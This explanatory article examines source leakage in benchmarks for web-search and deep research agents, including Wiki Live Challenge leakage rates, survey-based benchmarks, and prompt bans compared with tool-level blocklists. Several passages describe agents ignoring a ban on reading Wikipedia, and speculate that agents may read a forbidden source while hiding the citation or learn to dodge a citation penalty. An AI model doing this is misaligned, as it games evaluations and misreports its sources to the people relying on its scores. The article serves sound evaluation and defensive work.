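# Source leakage in benchmarks for web-search agents: why telling an agent not to open the answer article often fails, and what blocking it in the search tool achieves

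## How a search agent can reach the answer it is being tested on

A search agent is a language model that issues web queries, opens pages and answers from what it reads. Developers usually call it a deep research agent if it does this over many steps and then writes a report. They test such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Each question or task has a reference answer, and a person or a program grades the agent's output against it.

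Many benchmark makers take their reference answers from public documents, such as a Wikipedia article, a survey of a research field or a bank of exam questions. The test depends on the agent working without that document, which its instructions may or may not require. But the agent can search the web and find the document there. If the agent retrieves it during the test, which is called source leakage, the score may measure copying. The final answer may not reveal this, since a copied answer and a researched one can match word for word.

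### One search, from query to answer

Anthropic's developer documentation for its *Web search tool* includes an example in which a Claude model looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon. The model decides from the prompt that it needs to search and writes the query "claude shannon birth date". Anthropic's software runs the query and returns a list of results, each with an address, a title, some content and the date the page was last updated. In the example, the result is Shannon's Wikipedia article. Its content enters the model's context window, the text the model can draw on while it writes, and the model answers with Shannon's date and place of birth and a citation.

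Search engines often return only short snippets, so opening a page is usually a second operation. With Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the model gives an address and the tool returns the full text of the page or PDF. Anthropic estimates that an average web page is about 2,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a research paper about 125,000. The model can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as in the user's message, search results or a page it fetched earlier. After reading a page, the model searches again or answers.

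Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write this loop down formally. At each step *t* the agent reasons (τ*ₜ*), acts (*aₜ*) and receives an observation (*oₜ*), so that a whole run on a question *q* is the sequence

*q*, (τ₀, *a*₀, *o*₀), (τ₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), …, (τ*_T*, *a_T*)

where the last action, *a_T*, is the answer. The sequence is the agent's trajectory. The notation is useful because it locates the leak: whatever the agent picked up from the web during the test came in through one of the observations. Between each action and its observation sits the harness, the software that gives the agent its tools, runs the test and records what happens.

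An agent can sometimes learn what is on a page without opening it. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave their agents a search tool that returned five documents per query, each cut to its first 512 tokens. For 86.5% of the questions, the answer appeared in the first 512 tokens of at least one document known to contain it. A rule that applies only to opening pages would not cover any of these cases.

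### Where a restriction can act

The simplest restriction is a line in the prompt, such as "do not read Wikipedia". This prompt-level restriction is easy to add and requires no access to the search software, but if the model does not follow it, the tool still returns the page. With a tool-level restriction, the search tool enforces the rule. Anthropic's documentation makes the same distinction for the number of searches. Developers can use the prompt to influence how readily Claude searches, but to enforce a limit they have to set a parameter on the tool, which then returns an error for any search beyond that number.

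A cap on searches acts on the query before it goes out. A harness could also refuse queries that contain the benchmark's name or a long string of words from the question. That would catch an agent searching for the test itself, but it would do little to keep the agent from finding source articles, because an ordinary query about the topic can return them.

Anthropic's search tool lets a developer filter the result list with either a blocklist, whose sites never appear, or an allowlist, whose sites are the only ones that appear. Each entry can be a whole domain or a path within one. The fetch tool has its own domain lists and returns an error when the agent requests a forbidden page. If a developer blocks a site only in the search tool, the agent could still reach it by following a link from a permitted site, because the fetch tool can open addresses found on earlier pages.

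All of these rules filter what the agent sees of the web. The alternative is to replace the web with a fixed corpus of documents, as Chen and colleagues did for 830 questions, using 100,195 documents. The agent can then retrieve only what is in the corpus, although someone still has to check what was included.

The last opportunity to catch a leak comes at scoring, after the run. An auditor can search the trajectories for the address of the source article or the benchmark's own wording, then discount the affected answers. This doesn't prevent leaks, but it shows how often they happened. A better check is to rerun the same questions with the leaking source blocked, because the drop in score gives some idea of how much the leak helped. Auditing requires full trajectories, which many commercial systems do not expose. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on Tongyi Deep Research, an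 openly available agent from Alibaba, partly because they could inspect its queries, visited pages and reasoning.

### Why the reference answers are on the open web

Grading a long research report is hard without a good report to compare it with, and commissioning good reports from experts is slow and expensive. Published articles solve this problem because competent people have already written them, and often others have reviewed them.

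*Wiki Live Challenge* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to write encyclopedia articles, criticises earlier benchmarks for using reference texts that were written by language models or gathered from the web, with no guarantee of quality. It instead uses 100 of Wikipedia's Good Articles, which have passed a review against set editorial criteria. *ReportBench* (2025) similarly uses 678 peer-reviewed academic surveys, articles that summarise the research on a topic, from the preprint server arXiv. It treats each survey's reference list as the gold standard for what an agent should find.

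Building a benchmark from existing surveys saves considerable work. For *SurGE* (2025), another benchmark of this kind, two annotators judged each candidate survey on its citation impact, coverage, structure and choice of citations. This took an average of ten minutes per paper, whereas writing each survey presumably took months, and 205 surveys passed. *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026) also used existing surveys, starting from 1,125 candidates on arXiv and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers.

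The qualities that make a document a good reference answer also make it easy to find. SurGE required at least 20 citations, and DeepSurvey-Bench also set citation thresholds. A well-cited survey on a free public server, with the word "survey" in its title, is close to the ideal result for an agent asked to survey that topic, and a competent human researcher would look for one first.

### The source article and the answer key copy

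An invented example shows the two ways an agent can come across the answer to a test question. A benchmark maker writes a question from an encyclopedia article about the Cape Orrin lighthouse: "Who rebuilt the Cape Orrin lighthouse after the fire of 1871, and from what material?" The reference answer is "Ada Merrin, cast iron". The maker expects the agent to piece this together from shipping notices, an engineer's obituary and a foundry's accounts.

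In one run, the agent searches for the lighthouse, opens the encyclopedia article and finds both facts in its third paragraph. This is source leakage, even though the article was written for ordinary readers before the test existed. The agent still has to find the right page and sentence, but it doesn't have to piece the facts together itself.

In another run, the agent pastes the question into the search engine and finds an answer key copy, a dataset file uploaded by a third party. One row contains the question, word for word, and the answer, "Ada Merrin, cast iron". The agent can use this file without understanding anything about lighthouses. If the benchmark maker had recorded the wrong material, the agent would copy the mistake and receive full marks.

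The source article and copies of the answer key also call for different defences. A benchmark maker knows which article a question came from and can block its address, though mirrors and translations may remain, but nobody has a list of the answer key copies. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, point out that anyone with access to a restricted dataset can upload it again without the restriction, and that questions from popular datasets also end up on sites such as personal blogs. They found that agents retrieved pages containing answer keys from a single dataset-hosting site for about 3% of questions in three widely used benchmarks.

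Han and colleagues introduced the name search-time contamination for this. Their formal definition covers retrieved material that gives clues to an answer because it derives from the test set. Read strictly, that leaves out the source article, because the test was derived from the article. Wang and colleagues include the source article as the middle of three levels of severity. In the wider sense, search-time contamination means retrieving any material during the test that the test assumes the agent will not have, including the source article and copies of the answer key. A study that counts only answer key copies can therefore report a rate near zero for a benchmark whose source articles are retrieved very often.

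### The older problem of training contamination

Researchers worried about leaked test questions well before models could search. Their concern was training contamination, where a model's training data includes the test's questions or answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems commissioned in the style of the benchmark GSM8k. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Contamination was still a problem in 2026, when OpenAI explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on that programming benchmark, partly because every leading model it tested could reproduce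 the reference solution or specifics of the task text for some tasks.

Training contamination is in the model before the test begins, so a search filter cannot remove it. Search-time contamination occurs when the agent retrieves the answer during the test, where the harness can block it and the trajectory records it. A benchmark published after a model was trained cannot have influenced that training, but the model can still find the answer key by searching. Blocking the source does not rule out training contamination, because an agent whose score holds up may have remembered the facts or found them elsewhere.

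### Leakage depends on what the test claims to measure

Someone who asks about the Cape Orrin lighthouse would want the agent to open the encyclopedia article. An agent that avoided the article and spent an hour on foundry accounts would be a worse product. Opening the article is a fault only when the score is meant to show that the agent did the work itself.

In *CLEAR*, a study of a medical question-answering system, Wang, Zhao and Chen (2026) checked every retrieval trace by hand and found no page that contained a benchmark question together with its answer. However, on PubMedQA, whose questions were written from the abstracts of biomedical papers, the system's web search retrieved the source paper in about 42% of cases. The researchers defend this as the expected behaviour of an effective retrieval system. Their argument is fairly strong for PubMedQA, because its creators intended each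 question to be answerable from the abstract. It would be much weaker for ReportBench, where the task is to find the relevant literature, because an agent can skip that task by opening the published survey and copying its reference list.

Four benchmarks come up repeatedly in work on search-time contamination, which threatens a different claim about each. *Humanity’s Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 expert-written questions that a quick internet search should not be able to answer. Yet web access raised the score of Grok 4, a model xAI released in 2025, from 25.4% to 38.6%. Some of that gain may well come from legitimate research, but we cannot tell from the score alone how much came from copying.

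GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled non-experts scored only 34% on it, despite spending over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. That score suggests that ordinary web pages help little with these questions, but an agent could still find the answers on a page that lists them.

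*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, each with a single indisputable answer. SimpleQA tests whether a model knows what it knows. Giving the model web search changes what the benchmark measures even if nothing leaks, because looking a fact up is a different skill from recalling it.

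BrowseComp comes closest to a pure test of search, with 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but short and easy to check. The agent is supposed to find pages that contain the answer, but finding a copy of the answer key spoils the result. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) notes that BrowseComp's questions and answers increasingly circulate in papers, leaderboards and logs, which an agent can find while taking the test.

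## Wikipedia articles that agents were told not to read

*Wiki Live Challenge* provides the clearest case so far of a prompt-level restriction failing. It told agents to write encyclopedia articles on subjects that Wikipedia already covered, without using Wikipedia, and counted how often each agent cited the Wikipedia article it was supposed to match. One product cited that article in a third of its statements.

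### The task and the rule

The reference articles had to be good and too recent for the models to have memorised. The researchers collected every Wikipedia article created between March 1 and December 1, 2025, and found 304 that had passed the Good Article review. They ranked these by number of reference links and depth of section structure, dropped simple lists, and kept 100 articles from 15 subject areas.

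The reference versions were saved on December 15 and the agents' articles were collected between December 15 and 19, so all 100 original Wikipedia articles were online while the agents worked.

The benchmark scores writing and facts separately. For writing, the researchers drew 39 criteria from Wikipedia's editorial guidelines, such as whether the opening section can stand on its own and whether the text avoids promotional words like "legendary". A judge model, Gemini-2.5-pro, compares the agent's article with the original and picks a winner on each criterion. The writing score is the share of criteria that the agent wins. The judge's choices matched human decisions in 83.59% of 390 comparisons.

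The fact score uses the original article as an answer key, so leakage threatens it more directly. A second model, Gemini-2.5-flash, breaks the original into separate facts. For each fact, the software finds the ten most relevant statements in the agent's article, and the model decides whether they agree with it. Coverage is the average result:

Coverage = (1/|*F*|) Σ Fact(*fᵢ*, *G*)

Here *F* is the set of facts in the Wikipedia article and *G* is the set of statements in the agent's article. Fact(*fᵢ*, *G*) is 1 if the agent's statements agree with fact *fᵢ*, and 0 if they omit or contradict it. An agent that paraphrased the whole original would score close to 1.

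The task prompts prohibited access to Wikipedia. Some products ask the user to confirm the direction of the research before they begin. The annotators gave a standard reply that ended with "Always exclude the search or reading of Wikipedia pages," so these products received the rule twice.

The annotators ran six systems through their public web interfaces: the deep research products of Perplexity, OpenAI (o3), Google (Gemini-2.5-pro), Alibaba (Qwen-3-max) and ByteDance (Doubao), and xAI's Grok Deep Search. The company behind each product controls the search engine, the page reader and any filters, so a tester can change only the prompt. The researchers ran a seventh system, Google's Gemini-3-pro Deep Research, through an API.

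They ran the remaining four on their own machines, along with the search and page-reading software, so they could have added a filter as well as a prompt. Two were versions of LangChain Open Deep Research, an open-source framework, running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The others were Tongyi Deep Research and Deep Researcher, another openly available agent.

### How often the agents cited the forbidden article

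The leakage rate in this study is the share of an agent's statements that cite the target Wikipedia article. The table shows it next to the two scores.

| System | How the testers ran it | Statements citing the target | Fact coverage | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research | Web interface | 33.77% | 29.21% | 27.38% |
| Gemini-3-pro Deep Research | API | 23.35% | 28.83% | 58.33% |
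| Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research | Web interface | 14.74% | 30.76% | 35.18% |
| Qwen-3-max Deep Research | Web interface | 4.67% | 22.22% | 25.15% |
| LangChain (GPT-4.1) | Local | 1.13% | 7.08% | 20.67% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | Web interface | 0.83% | 25.12% | 31.08% |
| LangChain (GPT-5) | Local | 0.09% | 20.96% | 53.62% |
| Doubao Deep Research | Web interface | 0.00% | 22.97% | 19.13% |
| Grok Deep Search | Web interface | 0.00% | 20.73% | 28.38% |
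| Tongyi Deep Research | Local | No figure | 22.73% | 15.05% |
| Deep Researcher | Local | No figure | 5.62% | 2.28% |

The rule clearly failed for three systems, two of them from Google. It seems to have worked for LangChain with GPT-5, which cited a source for nearly everything it wrote, so its citations would probably have shown if it was relying on the target article. The 1.13% for LangChain with GPT-4.1 is much weaker evidence that the agent obeyed, because that version cited very little. Tongyi and Deep Researcher have no rate because they often failed to format their citations properly.

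Products may rank differently on other tasks than they do in this table. *TaxoBench* (2026) audited 504 runs on topics taken from academic surveys and found that agents retrieved the source survey 119 times. Qwen accounted for 77 of these retrievals, and Perplexity and Gemini for eight each.

A rate of 14.74% could mean that Gemini-2.5-pro used the target article a little in most of its reports or heavily in a few. The method of matching statements to citations can also inflate the figure. If a statement has no citation of its own, the extraction model assigns it the next one in the text. One Wikipedia link at the end of a paragraph can therefore mark every uncited sentence before it as leaked, even if the agent found some of those facts elsewhere.

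### Whether access to the article raised the scores

The researchers removed every statement that cited the target article before calculating coverage. A Wikipedia fact then counted as covered only if one of the remaining statements agreed with it. The table shows coverage after this removal, which eliminated about a third of Perplexity's statements.

The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent tested on another benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II. According to the report, a sentence that cites a blocked source article scores −1 on the grading item it was meant to satisfy. This is harsher than the repair, which only cancels the benefit of using the article. But both methods work only if the agent cites the article where it got the fact. An agent trained against the −1 penalty could learn to leave out the citation and keep reading the article.

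*Wiki Live Challenge* concludes that access to Wikipedia does not guarantee a good article, and cites Perplexity, which had the most leakage, and LangChain with GPT-5, which had almost none. The writing scores support this, since Perplexity came sixth of the eleven systems and LangChain with GPT-5 came second.

Coverage looks different, because the three systems that cited the target most also have the three highest coverage scores (30.76%, 29.21% and 28.83%). The next best system reached 25.12%, and LangChain with GPT-5, the researchers' example of success without leakage, came eighth. If leakage and coverage were unrelated among the nine systems that have both figures, the same three would have about a 1 in 84 chance of topping both lists. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, since two of the three are Google products and may well share a search system.

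The same three systems also contradicted Wikipedia least often, in 7.62% to 7.79% of their statements, compared with at least 9.12% for the other eight. But copying automatically lowers the conflict rate, because a faithful copy of the Wikipedia article cannot contradict it. If the rate includes statements that cite the target article, and none of those contradicts it, Perplexity's other statements would have a conflict rate of about 11.7%, one of the highest in the test.

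One explanation for the high coverage is that the repair left some leakage. In the invented lighthouse example from the previous section, an agent opens the encyclopedia article, learns that Ada Merrin rebuilt the tower, searches for her name, and finds and cites her obituary. The repair keeps the statement that Merrin rebuilt the tower, although the agent probably wouldn't have known to search for her without the article. An article's reference list helps in the same way, because it points the agent to the editors' sources.

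The other explanation is that these three systems are better at searching. A system that finds more pages will find both the Wikipedia article and the newspaper reports and journal papers behind it. Leakage and coverage would then rise together even if the system gained nothing from the article.

The table offers some support for this. Gemini-2.5-pro cited the target less than half as often as Perplexity did, yet covered slightly more facts. It also left out more than two thirds of the original's facts, which would be odd if it had been copying whole articles and hiding the source. The researchers examined the article about parasitic ants in detail and found that every system missed precise figures such as gene counts.

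The repair can also remove too much. If an agent found a fact in both a newspaper and the Wikipedia article but cited only Wikipedia, it loses credit for research it did. So the repaired score may be too high or too low, and the published numbers aren't enough to tell which.

Rerunning the test with the articles blocked could help show whether Perplexity's lead came from reading them or from better search. Each agent would get the same 100 topics and the same prompt, but the testers would remove the target articles and their known copies from both the search results and the page reader. If Perplexity's repaired coverage fell from 29% to about 22%, where most of the agents with little leakage are, its lead came from the article. If it stayed near 29%, better search is the likelier explanation. Doubao and Grok would be a useful comparison because their scores should hardly change. A sharp drop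 would suggest that they had been reading the articles without citing them. Each condition would need several runs, since an agent can find different pages each time.

The block has to be in the tools. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for academic research agents, shows the problem with relying on the prompt instead. To check whether agents were using papers published after the source paper, the researchers added a date limit to the prompt and ran the test again. Retrieval accuracy barely changed, from 25.18% to 25.27%, and they concluded that the later papers had a negligible effect. But the score would also have stayed the same if the agents had ignored the date limit.

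Only the companies could do this rerun for the six web products. Outsiders could do a partial test with the articles already collected. Some Wikipedia facts come from printed books or paywalled pages, which an agent could not easily have read. If the systems that leaked most beat the others by a wider margin on those facts than on the rest, hidden use of the Wikipedia article becomes more likely.

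### What the leakage rate misses

The rate counts citations, but an agent can read a page without citing it. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that search-enabled models listed in their logs with the pages they cited, across nearly 14,000 answers to real users. Perplexity's Sonar models visited a median of ten pages and cited five.

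OpenAI's GPT-4o models appeared to cite nearly everything they read, but the researchers suspected that the logs were incomplete, partly because 7% of the citations pointed to pages that the logs didn't include. These were ordinary search answers from March and April 2025, and deep research products may behave differently. Still, the 0.00% rate for Doubao and Grok could mean that they never opened the target articles or that they opened them but cited something else.

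The instruction may make an agent more likely to read the Wikipedia article without citing it. A model that has already seen the article can appear to comply by leaving Wikipedia out of its references. No trajectories from these products are available to check whether this happened.

A citation is also poor evidence of where a fact came from. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested reports by 14 models and found that the links almost always worked and usually led to relevant pages, but the pages failed to support the claims in up to about half of cases. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, the checking model found support in the cited pages for only 28.27% of Perplexity's statements, though the researchers warn that paywalls and badly placed citations lower this figure. Even so, agents may sometimes cite the target article for a statement that came from somewhere else, or cite another page for a statement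 they took from the article.

The leakage rate also misses some violations, because the prompt banned all of Wikipedia but the researchers counted only citations of the target article. An agent could break the rule by citing a dozen other Wikipedia pages, each repeating part of the target article, and still have a leakage rate of zero.

The count also leaves out copies on other sites. *What did Elon change?* (2025) examined Grokipedia, an encyclopedia produced by xAI's model Grok, when it had 885,279 articles. Some had a footer with the words "is adapted from Wikipedia", and these were much closer to the Wikipedia originals than articles without the footer were. An agent that read such a copy would have read Wikipedia's text at a different address. Copies of the 100 target articles may have been rarer, since the originals were at most nine months old.

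### Why a rule in the prompt can fail

*Wiki Live Challenge* recorded that agents cited the forbidden article, but not why they did so. The evidence on causes comes from experiments with other tasks, so using it to explain these products' behavior is an inference.

Language models can often follow prohibitions. In *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a word without using certain related words, as in the party game Taboo. Without the ban, the models avoided those related words in only 25% to 34% of descriptions. With it, compliance was 72.2% even with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and higher with it on.

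Results vary widely between models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tests whether models can write without a given letter. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted the task but used the letter 566 times, and GPT-5.5 did so eight times. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times, but in 443 of those cases it declined the task as impossible and used the letter in its explanation. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) adds that a model can use a forbidden word less often, which shows it has understood the prohibition, and still fail to comply.

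A model can follow a short rule about words more easily than a rule about which sources to read, because it chooses every word it writes but can't control what a search returns.

#### The text arrives before the agent can decide

An agent that follows the rule and doesn't open the Wikipedia article can still see part of it. In the standard setup, as *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, the search returns a snippet of the article before the agent decides whether to open it.

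This follows from how the tools work, but how much snippets contributed to the measured leakage is a guess. A snippet is short, so it could account for a few facts, such as a date or a definition. Snippets are unlikely to explain why a third of Perplexity's statements cited the target article, unless Perplexity's search tool returns much longer extracts.

#### The agent that searches may never see the rule

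In some research systems, a lead agent, often called an orchestrator, plans the research and writes instructions for sub-agents that do the searching. In the experiments in *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), each sub-agent started with no context except the subtask that the orchestrator had written for it. With this setup, if the orchestrator leaves out "do not read Wikipedia", the sub-agent can read Wikipedia without violating any instruction it was given.

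Orchestrators often misstated the subtasks they delegated. One had to find the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club* but told its sub-agent to look for a film of that title. On facts more recent than the models' training data, single agents averaged 75% accuracy and orchestrators that had to delegate averaged 66%.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how well models write these instructions. It gave 33 commercial models a list of sub-agent roles and a shuffled set of pieces of information, and asked them to give each role all the information it needed and nothing else. The models succeeded in 17.2% of cases on average, and the best, GPT-5.5, in 62.0%. A model could fail by including unneeded information as well as by omitting something, so the results don't show how often a prohibition would be left out.

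Neither study tested a ban on a source. The companies behind the web products also don't show testers the instructions that pass between components, so outsiders can't tell whether the Wikipedia rule reached the component that ran the searches. A capable model could produce a report full of forbidden citations because the rule was lost along the way, or because the model received the rule but didn't follow it.

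#### Long runs weaken the rule

A research agent may read dozens of pages between the user's instruction and its last search. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested whether models keep following rules over a long conversation. The models read eight formatting rules near the start, then worked through a scripted software fault. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At a point between the 5th and 25th turn, the script called for a detailed report, which Gamage checked against the rules.

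With no extra material in the context, Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the same ban fell from 60% to 10%. Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model, broke the ban only twice in 363 trials, so the decline is not inevitable.

Most of the other prohibitions held up well. At turn 25, Mistral still avoided the word "however" in every trial. Compliance fell sharply mainly for the bans on bullet points and, with Mistral, code blocks, which models tend to use in technical reports. A prohibition may wear off fastest when it goes against a strong habit. Opening the most relevant search result is probably such a habit for a search agent, but Gamage tested formatting rules, not rules about sources.

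An agent can also lose the rule during a long run. When its history grows too long for its context window, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found that agents never overstepped their limits when the summary included them, but did so in up to 87% of runs when it left them out. *Governance Decay* (2026) found the same kind of failure across seven model families. A summary of a research task will record the topic and the findings so far, but it could easily omit a sentence about Wikipedia. It is not known whether any of the products in this test summarised its history this way.

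The same problem occurs in robot control. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026), which deals with robot arms that must avoid an obstacle, argues that even a stronger model remains at risk of violating a constraint that exists only in the prompt. The paper's software stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks the route before the arm moves. The equivalent for a search agent would be a blocklist.

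#### The agent may not recognise a copy

An agent can easily recognize Wikipedia by its address, but copies of its articles on other sites are harder to identify. On Grokipedia, the notice that a text comes from Wikipedia is at the bottom of the page. The page-reading tool that Stojanovska and colleagues used shortened the pages it returned, so an agent using a similar tool could read most of a long article without seeing the notice.

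Copies of the article on other sites can't explain any of the leakage in the table, because the researchers counted only citations of the target article at Wikipedia itself. Those agents, or at least some part of each system, had the article's address. The rate does not capture any leakage through copies.

#### Nobody sees the rule being broken

The harness can record when a filter blocks a page, but a prompt rule leaves no such record. If the agent ignores the rule, the search runs as usual and the report looks normal. Without the agent's trajectory, which Wang and colleagues want companies to disclose, a tester can catch a violation only if the agent cites the forbidden page.

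The orchestrator may be no better informed. In the *Lost in Delegation* experiments, it received only each sub-agent's final answer, without the queries or pages behind it. In one case, the orchestrator told a sub-agent to get economic data from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The sub-agent didn't report the problem, and the orchestrator kept making requests that failed for the same reason. If a sub-agent had read a forbidden page, an orchestrator that saw only final answers would have had no way to notice, so it wouldn't have known to repeat the rule.

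### How FreshWiki kept the article out

In an earlier project with nearly the same task, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) did not rely on the agent to avoid the source article. Their paper, *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, describes STORM, a system that researches a topic, drafts an outline and writes an article. They tested it on FreshWiki, a dataset of good-quality Wikipedia articles chosen from the 100 most-edited pages of each month between February 2022 and September 2023. Like *Wiki Live Challenge*, FreshWiki uses recent articles to guard against training contamination.

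STORM sends its queries to You.com, a commercial search service. In the tests, the researchers excluded the original Wikipedia article from the results, so the language model did not receive it from a search and had no instruction about it to follow. The person running the program enters the article's address along with the topic. This kind of exclusion removes the whole result, including the snippet, before the model sees the list.

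STORM excluded only the Wikipedia article that served as the reference answer, a much narrower restriction than the ban in *Wiki Live Challenge*. It looks up Wikipedia articles on related topics and uses their tables of contents to decide which questions to ask. Allowing these articles arguably suits the purpose of the test better, since a human researcher would also look at them, but they may repeat some of the facts that the agent is supposed to find for itself. A filter that checks only for the original address would also miss copies of the excluded article on other sites.

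Shao and colleagues could do this because they had written the software that ran the searches. The *Wiki Live Challenge* researchers could do the same for the four systems they ran on their own machines, but not for the six they reached through a web page.

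## Survey papers as reference answers: frequent leakage, uncertain gain

In one test that asked agents to write academic surveys, 86% of the reports by Google's deep research agent drew heavily on the published survey they had to match. The published comparisons don't make clear whether this raised the agent's score. They show small differences in both directions, and most of them compare different questions or different mixes of agents.

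Wiki Live Challenge told agents not to read Wikipedia, but four benchmarks that draw on survey papers mostly left the source open and looked for leakage later. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) asked systems to write surveys on topics that human experts had already covered. *RESEARCHQA* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turned published surveys into 21,400 questions with grading criteria. *TaxoBench* gave agents a survey's topic and asked them to find the relevant papers and sort them into a tree. *ADRA-Bank* used both surveys and ordinary research papers to test planning, retrieval and reasoning.

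| Benchmark | Rule in the prompt | Block in the tools | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | None | None | A program flagged reports, then people read them |
| *TaxoBench* | None at first; a later re-test told agents not to copy existing surveys | None | A program matched titles |
| Li and colleagues | A date cutoff | Source surveys removed for five systems, but not for eight ready-made agents | A program matched titles |
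| *ADRA-Bank* | A date limit, in one test | None | Scores compared with and without the date limit |

### How often the agents used the survey

Guo and colleagues gave 11 systems 100 topics each, ten from each of ten disciplines, and collected 1,062 usable reports. Two of the systems were deep research agents (from Google and Alibaba), seven were programs designed to write surveys, and two were language models without search.

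The audit first used a program to search each report's reference list and main text for the title of the matching human survey, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and version numbers. The researchers then checked every flagged report by hand. They discarded references to other surveys on similar topics and confirmed a leak only if a substantial part of the report was clearly based on the matching survey.

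| Type of system | Reports | Confirmed leaks | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research agents | 197 | 93 | 47.21% |
| Dedicated survey-writing systems | 665 | 46 | 6.92% |
| Models without search | 200 | 2 | 1.00% |

The two agents behind the 47% average had very different leakage rates. Google's Gemini leaked in 85.9% of its reports and Alibaba's Qwen in 8.2%. The two leaks from models without search presumably came from memory, which makes them training contamination.

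In *TaxoBench*, the order of the two agents was reversed. Qwen made most of the retrievals of the source survey, while Gemini made few. OpenAI's o3 made the fewest, with four.

The counting method may explain part of this. *TaxoBench* counted a retrieval whenever the survey's title appeared among the papers an agent listed. Qwen's 77 retrievals came from 72 runs, so it must have listed some surveys more than once, and fewer than 119 runs in total must have been affected. The prompt contained the survey's exact title, so an agent could have listed the survey without opening it. The manual check by Guo and colleagues is stronger evidence because it required signs that the agent had used the text.

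Surveys often cite earlier surveys, so *TaxoBench* also needed a rule for telling leaks from normal citations. It counted a citation as legitimate if the agent listed a different survey that was among the source survey's expert-chosen papers, which happened 2,542 times. Another 37 retrievals reached a different survey from the benchmark that was not among those papers, and *TaxoBench* reported these separately. An audit that treated every survey as a leak would have found more than 20 times as many leaks.

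Li and colleagues tested 18 systems on about 3,750 questions. They counted an answer as a leak if its reference section included the title of the source survey, allowing for small differences in wording. Six of the eight ready-made search agents cited the source in 21% to 30% of their answers. Perplexity's basic sonar model cited it in 18%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Google search in 2%.

For five other systems, the researchers wrote the search software themselves and removed the source surveys from the results. None of these systems cited a source survey. The five models tested without any search cited one in 3% to 8% of answers, apparently from memory. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, cited the source survey in 4% of its answers without search, 30% with open web search and 0% with filtered search.

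### What happened to the scores

Guo and colleagues scored the reports in three ways. In the first, a judge model rated the outline, content and references from 1 to 5, using criteria for the report's discipline. It did not compare the report with the matching survey.

The other two measures do make that comparison. Both split the report and the survey into entries, which are section titles, section texts or titles of cited papers. The first, an alignment F1 score, pairs each entry in the report with at most one entry in the survey. A pair counts as a match if its similarity is at least 0.95. With *m* entries in the report, *n* in the survey and *k* matches, the score is

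P = (1/*m*) Σ ω(*e*), R = *k*/*n*, F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

The sum runs over the matched entries. Each entry *e* has the weight ω(*e*) = exp(−*s*), where *s* is its similarity to the most similar other entry in the same report. The weight shrinks as the similarity grows, and an exact duplicate has a weight of about 0.37.

The second measure, MaxSim, finds the survey entry closest to each report entry and averages how far the similarity exceeds the threshold. Several report entries can match the same survey passage, so if an agent borrowed one paragraph and repeated it ten times, MaxSim would count all ten copies, while the F1 score would count one match and reduce its weight.

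One-to-one matching protects the F1 score only against repetition, although Guo and colleagues argue that it makes the score robust to leakage. An agent that copied every section of the survey once would match all of them and reach the maximum recall of 1. The reports' short length probably limited copying more than the matching did in this test. Gemini's reports had about a third as many words and references as the human surveys, and Qwen's had even fewer.

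The researchers then removed the 93 leaked reports and calculated the scores again.

| Measure | All 197 reports | 104 reports without a confirmed leak |
|---|---|---|
| Outline (1–5) | 3.53 | 3.50 |
| Content (1–5) | 4.32 | 4.29 |
| References (1–5) | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| Mean of the three (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.40 |
| Alignment F1 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| MaxSim | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The two columns describe different mixes of reports, so these numbers are less reassuring than they look. Each agent wrote half the reports before the removal, but 90 of the remaining reports came from Qwen and 14 from Gemini. This shift probably explains why MaxSim went up. Qwen averaged 0.37 on it and Gemini 0.28, so a group that is 87% Qwen would score about 0.36 even if leakage had no effect. The same calculation predicts the small fall in F1.

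The reported MaxSim margins are also too large for a threshold of 0.95. Similarity cannot exceed 1, so the average margin cannot exceed 0.05, but the reported values are several times larger. The software must have used a different threshold or rescaled the result.

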